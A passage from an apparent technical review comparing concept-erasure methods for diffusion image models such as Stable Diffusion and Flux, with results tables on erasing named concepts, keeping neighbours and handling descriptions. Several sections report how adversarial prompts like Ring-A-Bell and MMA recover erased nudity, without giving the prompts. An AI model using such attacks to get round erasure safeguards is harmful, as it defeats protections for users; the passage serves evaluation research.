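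In their own results, SEOT, which adjusts the text vectors during generation, caused no measurable movement at the layer where they compared displacement between targets, yet it stopped the target from appearing in 82.6% of pictures whose prompts named it. The theorem therefore does not establish that erasure does the same damage at every site, or give a reason to prefer any particular site.

Their experiments are more informative. They cover 13 methods and five targets (four animals and "castle"), with prompts that name the target, prompts for neighbouring concepts, and indirect prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack". The table shows selected results, averaged over the five targets.

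| Method | Part edited | Target removed when named (%) | Target drawn from indirect prompts (%) | Neighbours kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0 | 58.7 | 100 |
| UCE | Cross-attention | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| ESD | Cross-attention | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 |
| RECE | Cross-attention | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| EraseDiff | U-Net | 79.4 | 17.4 | 73.4 |
| SalUn | Selected denoiser weights | 93.7 | 12.8 | 58.4 |
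| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |

None of the 13 methods both removed more than 90% of the named targets and kept more than 80% of the neighbours on average. RECE, which searches for text vectors that still produce the target and erases those too, worked much better than UCE on indirect prompts but kept far fewer neighbours. Both methods edit cross-attention, so this trade-off appears even when the edited component is the same.

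Wider erasure does not always damage more neighbouring concepts, though. UCE and ESD removed the named target equally often in this test, but indirect prompts brought the target back half as often with UCE, which also preserved more neighbours. UCE's results varied widely between targets, so its lead may not hold for other concepts.

### When a neighbour is part of the target

The five neighbours of "dog" in this test are all dogs: "puppy", "labrador", "husky", "beagle" and "retriever". STEREO, an eraser that trains against learned ways of recovering the target, kept only 1.8% of them. Wang and colleagues count this as severe damage, but someone who wanted a model without dogs would call it success. Amara and colleagues treat "poodle" as another word for "dog", which erasure should also cover. The same picture can therefore count as a failure to generalize on one benchmark and as good retention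 on another.

This also weakens the evidence for the theorem. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse region, while donkeys cover 41% and zebras 30%. Much of the overlap is therefore among horses, which the edit should affect.

Wang and colleagues describe ESD's erasure of "snake" as one of the few clean erasures because it removed 97.9% of snakes prompted by that word and kept 81.3% of the neighbours. But those neighbours include cobras, pythons and rattlesnakes, so if the aim was to erase snakes, the edit mostly failed on more specific names. "Castle" is a better test because its neighbours include palaces and cathedrals, which are not castles. AdvUnlearn removed all the castles prompted by name and kept 83% of the neighbours.

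A fair test therefore needs to define the target's boundary first. For Grumpy Cat, "Tardar Sauce" belongs inside it, and Persian cats belong outside.

### What has to be equal before location gets the credit

Once the boundary is clear, a comparison between sites needs the same objective and training prompts, including any anchor prompts. The edits should also be equally strong, preserve other concepts equally well, and each be trained for a suitable number of steps. The table shows which of these conditions the main site comparisons meet.

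| Comparison | Objective | Training prompts | Strength and steps | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x and ESD-u on nudity, Gandikota and colleagues | Same | Same | Same settings | No object scores for ESD-x |
| ESD-x and ESD-u on CIFAR-10, Lu, Wang and colleagues | Same | Probably the same | Unequal erasure on names | Worse for ESD-u |
| Three sites, Kumari and colleagues | Same | Same | Learning rate chosen for each site | Slightly worse for cross-attention than for token embeddings |
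| Whole U-Net and cross-attention, Zhang and colleagues | Same | Same | Same learning rate, different steps | Sample pictures only |
| Receler and AdvUnlearn on synonyms, Amara and colleagues | Different | Different | Nearly equal erasure on names | Nearly equal |

None of these comparisons meets every condition. Kumari and colleagues come closest, and their result on misspellings holds up well. The token-embedding edit erased correctly spelled names at least as well as the cross-attention edit did. The cross-attention edit did slightly more damage, but the difference seems too small to explain its advantage on misspelled names.

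Comparisons between ESD-x and ESD-u are harder to interpret because ESD-u trains far more weights, so using the same η and number of steps does not make the edits equally strong. ESD-u may still generalize better, but the published scores are not enough to tell whether it does or whether its edit is just stronger and more damaging.

It would be fairer to compare models with similar erasure and preservation results than models trained with the same settings. Researchers could keep the objective and prompts fixed, fine-tune each component at several strengths, and select models that are equally good at erasing the concept's name and preserving closely related concepts. Any remaining difference on synonyms, descriptions and new scenes would be much better evidence about the effect of the component. Gandikota and colleagues published results for ESD-u at three guidance strengths, which is a start,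 but they did not publish matching results for ESD-x.

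## Newer models in which text and image share the same attention layers

Most of the experiments so far used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, whose U-Net receives text only through cross-attention. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, a model family from Black Forest Labs, replace the U-Net with a transformer. At each step, the transformer predicts a velocity, the direction in which the noisy image should move, instead of the noise. ESD's objective needs little change because velocities can replace noise predictions in its formula, but its two update sites are harder to transfer.

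### How joint attention works

Cross-attention reads the text vectors but never changes them. Joint attention puts text and image positions into one sequence:

Q = [Q_text ; Q_image], K = [K_text ; K_image], V = [V_text ; V_image]

output = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V

Image positions still attend to the text, as in cross-attention, and to each other, as in self-attention. But text positions now have queries too, so they attend to the image and to the other words. The model adds the result to the text vectors before the next layer. After a few layers, the vector at "cat" depends on the partly denoised image and the time step as well as the prompt.

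These models also have several text encoders. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large uses two CLIP encoders and T5, a language model trained only on text. FLUX.1-dev uses one CLIP encoder and T5. Farashah and colleagues explain that its T5 encoder provides the sequence of text vectors, while CLIP provides a single vector for the whole prompt. FLUX.1-dev combines that single vector with the time step and uses the result to scale and shift features throughout the network, so part of the prompt's influence bypasses the attention projections.

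### Why "cross-attention only" has no exact counterpart

Flux's early blocks, called dual-stream blocks, have separate projections for text and image, so training can change the text side alone. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), EraseAnything does this by training small added matrices on the text-side query and key projections. This is probably the closest match to a cross-attention edit, but the U-Net had no text-side queries. Training these queries changes what information the text vectors take from the image, which changes the input to every later layer. Flux's later blocks, called single-stream blocks, use the same weights for text and image, so an edit there affects both.

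Because text and image also share a softmax, a text-side edit changes how much image positions attend to one another. Suppose an image position gives 30% of its attention to the target's name, 10% to other words and 60% to the picture. If an edit removes all attention to the name, the remaining shares grow to about 14% and 86%. Most of the freed attention goes to the picture, whereas in a U-Net's cross-attention it would all go to other words.

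ESD-u has no exact counterpart either, because all the weights in the single-stream blocks process both text and image. Training only the image side of the dual-stream blocks is possible, but it would cover only part of the network.

The closed-form calculation is also harder to interpret in these models, because it assumes that a prompt's text vector c is the same in every layer and at every step, so that the overlap c·c′ determines how far an edit reaches. In joint attention, this assumption holds only before the first block. In later blocks, the overlap between "Grumpy Cat" and a description may grow or shrink as the picture forms.

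### An edited CLIP encoder next to an unedited T5

HiRM changes only the first block of a CLIP text encoder. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* tests the edited encoder in FLUX.1-dev without further training and leaves T5 unchanged. For comparison, it adapts ESD and Kumari and colleagues' method to Flux by training the modules that EraseAnything trains, so "ESD" in this test is neither ESD-x nor ESD-u.

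All the methods targeted nudity and were tested on I2P prompts, which use ordinary wording. The table gives the share of pictures flagged as nudity and the surviving share, which is the edited model's rate divided by the original model's. The last column gives the surviving share for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Part changed in Flux | Flagged, FLUX.1-dev (%) | Surviving, FLUX.1-dev (%) | Surviving, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (%) |
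|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | 4.49 | 100 | 100 |
| Diff-QuickFix | CLIP encoder | 4.44 | 99 | 11 |
| HiRM-R | CLIP encoder | 3.23 | 72 | 5 |
| UCE | Not specified | 3.27 | 73 | 5 |
| ESD | Text-side queries and keys | 2.93 | 65 | 21 |
| EraseAnything | Text-side queries and keys | 2.64 | 59 | Not tested |
| Kumari and colleagues | Text-side queries and keys | 1.83 | 41 | 6 |

Every method that ran on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux did much worse on Flux. The two CLIP edits and UCE declined the most. HiRM was about as effective as Kumari and colleagues' method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but on Flux it removed only 28% of the flagged pictures, compared with 59% for their method.

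The obvious explanation is that T5 still passes the prompt to the denoiser. This weakens Farashah and colleagues' bound, R_free + d/2, because in Flux the divergence d has to cover everything the denoiser receives. If T5 is unchanged, a classifier can tell target prompts from concept-free ones by T5's vectors alone. Then d stays close to its maximum of 2, and the bound limits the rate only to about 100%.

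HiRM looks stronger on prompts optimized to recover nudity. On one set of prompts from the Ring-A-Bell attack, the rate fell from 88% to 38%. But Moon and colleagues describe Ring-A-Bell as matching the target's CLIP representation, so its prompts may depend unusually heavily on the encoder that HiRM edits. The I2P result is a better guide to how HiRM handles ordinary wordings.

HiRM was more useful when combined with edits to the denoiser. Adding it to Kumari and colleagues' method lowered the I2P rate from 1.83% to 1.11%, and adding it to EraseAnything lowered the rate from 2.64% to 1.57%. If the two edits acted independently, multiplying the fractions of the original rate that remain after each edit would give 1.32% and 1.90%. Both combinations did slightly better, so HiRM's encoder edit apparently stops some prompts that the denoiser edits miss. Adding HiRM to ESD helped less, lowering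 the rate from 2.93% to 2.51%, when independent edits would have lowered it to 2.11%.

### TEA edits all the encoders

TEA closes the gap that HiRM leaves. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Farashah and colleagues trained both CLIP encoders and T5, each with its own discriminator. In T5, unlike in CLIP, each token can attend to later ones, so in "a nude woman in a forest" even the first "a" can carry information about nudity.

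Their tests provide little evidence about unseen ordinary prompts. For nudity, they used only attack prompts on this model and ran I2P only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. TEA lowered the attacks' average success rate from 42.8% to 7.5%. For artists' styles, the prompts referred to the artist. Erasing Van Gogh changed pictures in his style by 0.46 LPIPS and those in other artists' styles by 0.26, almost the same gap as on Stable Diffusion 1.4. TEA's ability to erase a named style therefore seems to carry over to this architecture, but these tests don't show whether it also erases the style when a prompt only describes it.

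Farashah and colleagues also copied the edited T5 and the matching CLIP encoder into FLUX.1-dev. Without any training on Flux, average attack success fell from 66.2% to 24.5%. This is 37% of the original attack success rate, compared with 18% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, so the same edited encoders left more of the concept when used with a different denoiser.

Comparing this with HiRM would not reliably show what editing T5 adds, because the two papers measured very different rates even for the unedited model. On prompts from the MMA attack, FLUX.1-dev scored 25.4% in the HiRM paper and 67.9% in the TEA paper. A fair test would apply the same objective to CLIP alone, to T5 alone and to both, and score all three models with the same detector.

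The measured rates also depend on the detector. When Farashah and colleagues inspected pictures that still counted as nudity after TEA, they found clothed people with visible shoulders or midriffs. They rescored the pictures with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge safety. On the MMA prompts, this lowered the share of pictures flagged from 67.9% to 11.5% for the unedited model and from 12.2% to 0.3% for TEA.

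False detections could also affect the I2P comparison, because the detector flagged so few of the unedited Flux's pictures. If one in 100 pictures from every model were a false detection, HiRM's surviving share would fall from 72% to 64% and that of Kumari and colleagues' method from 41% to 24%, so the denoiser edit would still have the lower share.

### Edits inside the Flux denoiser

CASE builds its edit from activations instead of text vectors, so it depends less on a fixed text vector than UCE does. Moon and colleagues compared it with a version built from text vectors on FLUX.1-dev, trying to erase three characters (Mickey Mouse, Pikachu and Buzz Lightyear) and protecting no related characters in either case. The text-based edit left the three characters appearing almost as often as before over much of the range of settings. The activation-based edit suppressed them far more and preserved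 other characters comparatively well.

By contrast, both versions erased Pikachu strongly on Stable Diffusion 1.5 when nothing was protected. Joint attention can't fully explain the difference, because the text-based edit was also weak on SDXL, a larger U-Net model with ordinary cross-attention. It may still contribute, since the text vectors that Flux uses in its later layers are no longer the ones the encoder produced.

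Moon and colleagues call the layers they edited in Flux cross-attention layers, but they don't say which projections they changed. All the training prompts named the character, and they don't specify whether any of the Flux test prompts left the name out. The experiment therefore supports using activations rather than text vectors, but it doesn't show that either works on prompts that describe the character without naming it.

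*FlowErase-RL* changes the objective more radically. It uses reinforcement learning on FLUX.1 Schnell, a faster version of Flux, and scores finished pictures. For an object such as a gas pump, the reward is the CLIP similarity between the picture x and the prompt c′ with the gas pump removed. For nudity, the reward also includes the scores of a safety classifier:

r = neutral score − 2 × sensitive score + CLIP(x, c′)

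The model draws several pictures for a prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Some batches instead use unrelated prompts, with a reward for matching the prompt and staying close to a reference picture. The better erasure is going, the larger the share of these batches.

The object tests used the template "an image of a" followed by the target's name, and training used similar templates. *FlowErase-RL* reduced recognition of the target to 0.8% of its original rate and kept other objects at 98%. ESD left both the targets and the other objects at 55%, so its damage was not specific to the target. EraseAnything left the targets at 79%. ESD and EraseAnything erased too little when prompts named the target for their results to show whether erasure extends to other wordings.

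I2P is a better test of new wording, because GPT-4 wrote the training prompts for nudity and real users wrote the benchmark's. On Flux, *FlowErase-RL* reduced detections of exposed body parts from 602 to 53, compared with 360 for EraseAnything and 419 for ESD. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced them from 743 to 29. FID improved slightly on Flux, from 22.0 to 21.3, but worsened on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 34.9 to 56.4. The paper does not state which weights were trained, so these results cannot show which component is best to fine-tune.

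### A test that includes descriptions

*Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* (Schechter and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing descriptions on Flux. Its method, ARCE, freezes FLUX.1-dev and adds one key and value to each attention layer. It trains only these "eraser" keys and a scale S.

Training starts with an eraser key equal to S times the key of the target's name. If an image position matches the name with a score of s, the name receives e^((1−S)s) times as much attention as the eraser, or about 5% as much when s = 3 and S = 2. The losses then lower attention to the name further while keeping attention to other words unchanged. During training, the eraser has the target's own value, so the picture can stay the same as attention shifts from the name to the eraser. After training, ARCE replaces this value with a neutral one, such as the value for "person", and an ordinary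 person should appear where Spiderman would have been.

The eraser key accompanies every prompt, even those that don't name Spiderman. An image position that starts to resemble him could therefore match the eraser key even if the prompt only describes him. In this respect ARCE is between ESD-x and ESD-u, because it adds a key alongside the text but the key's effect depends on image features.

The ten training prompts for each concept all contain its name. Two of the ten test prompts for each character or object describe it without naming it, such as "A masked hero scaling a wall" for Spiderman. The paper calls these prompts adversarial, but they are ordinary descriptions that a user might write.

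Its supplement reports a recognition rate of 0.20 for erased characters and objects, with no separate figure for descriptions. If all ten prompts count equally, that average could come from moderate success on every prompt, or from complete success on names and complete failure on descriptions. Erasure probably doesn't fail on every description, since one sample picture shows it working for a description of Spiderman in "web-patterned tights". Interpreting a separate score for descriptions would also require the unedited model's rate, because a description such as "Freshwater fish with fins", used for a tench, may rarely produce a tench even before erasure.

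### Which earlier findings still apply

Of the findings from earlier models, the importance of the training objective carries over best. In the HiRM team's test, ESD, EraseAnything and Kumari and colleagues' method all trained the same Flux projections, yet the share of erased content that survived on I2P ranged from 41% to 65%. In *FlowErase-RL*, training with batches of unrelated prompts eliminated gas pumps, which otherwise still appeared at 89% of their original rate. OPSD-Erase's success with Chinese prompts on Z-Image suggests that denoiser edits can still benefit from the text encoder representing different wordings similarly.

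The same attention layers now process text and image, so the claim that cross-attention stores a concept's name while other layers store its appearance no longer makes sense as stated. A narrower version might compare text-side with image-side projections in the dual-stream blocks. "Editing the text encoder" is also incomplete unless it specifies which encoder, and HiRM's results on Flux show how much that choice can matter.

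ESD-u's advantage over ESD-x on synonyms is untested in these models, since none of these papers compares training only the text side with training only the image side under the same objective. It is also unknown whether the result on misspellings holds. CLIP and T5 split words with different vocabularies, so "Grumpy Catt" becomes two different sequences of word pieces. An edit to the token embeddings would have to cover both sequences, and a misspelling it missed in either one could still make the model generate the cat.
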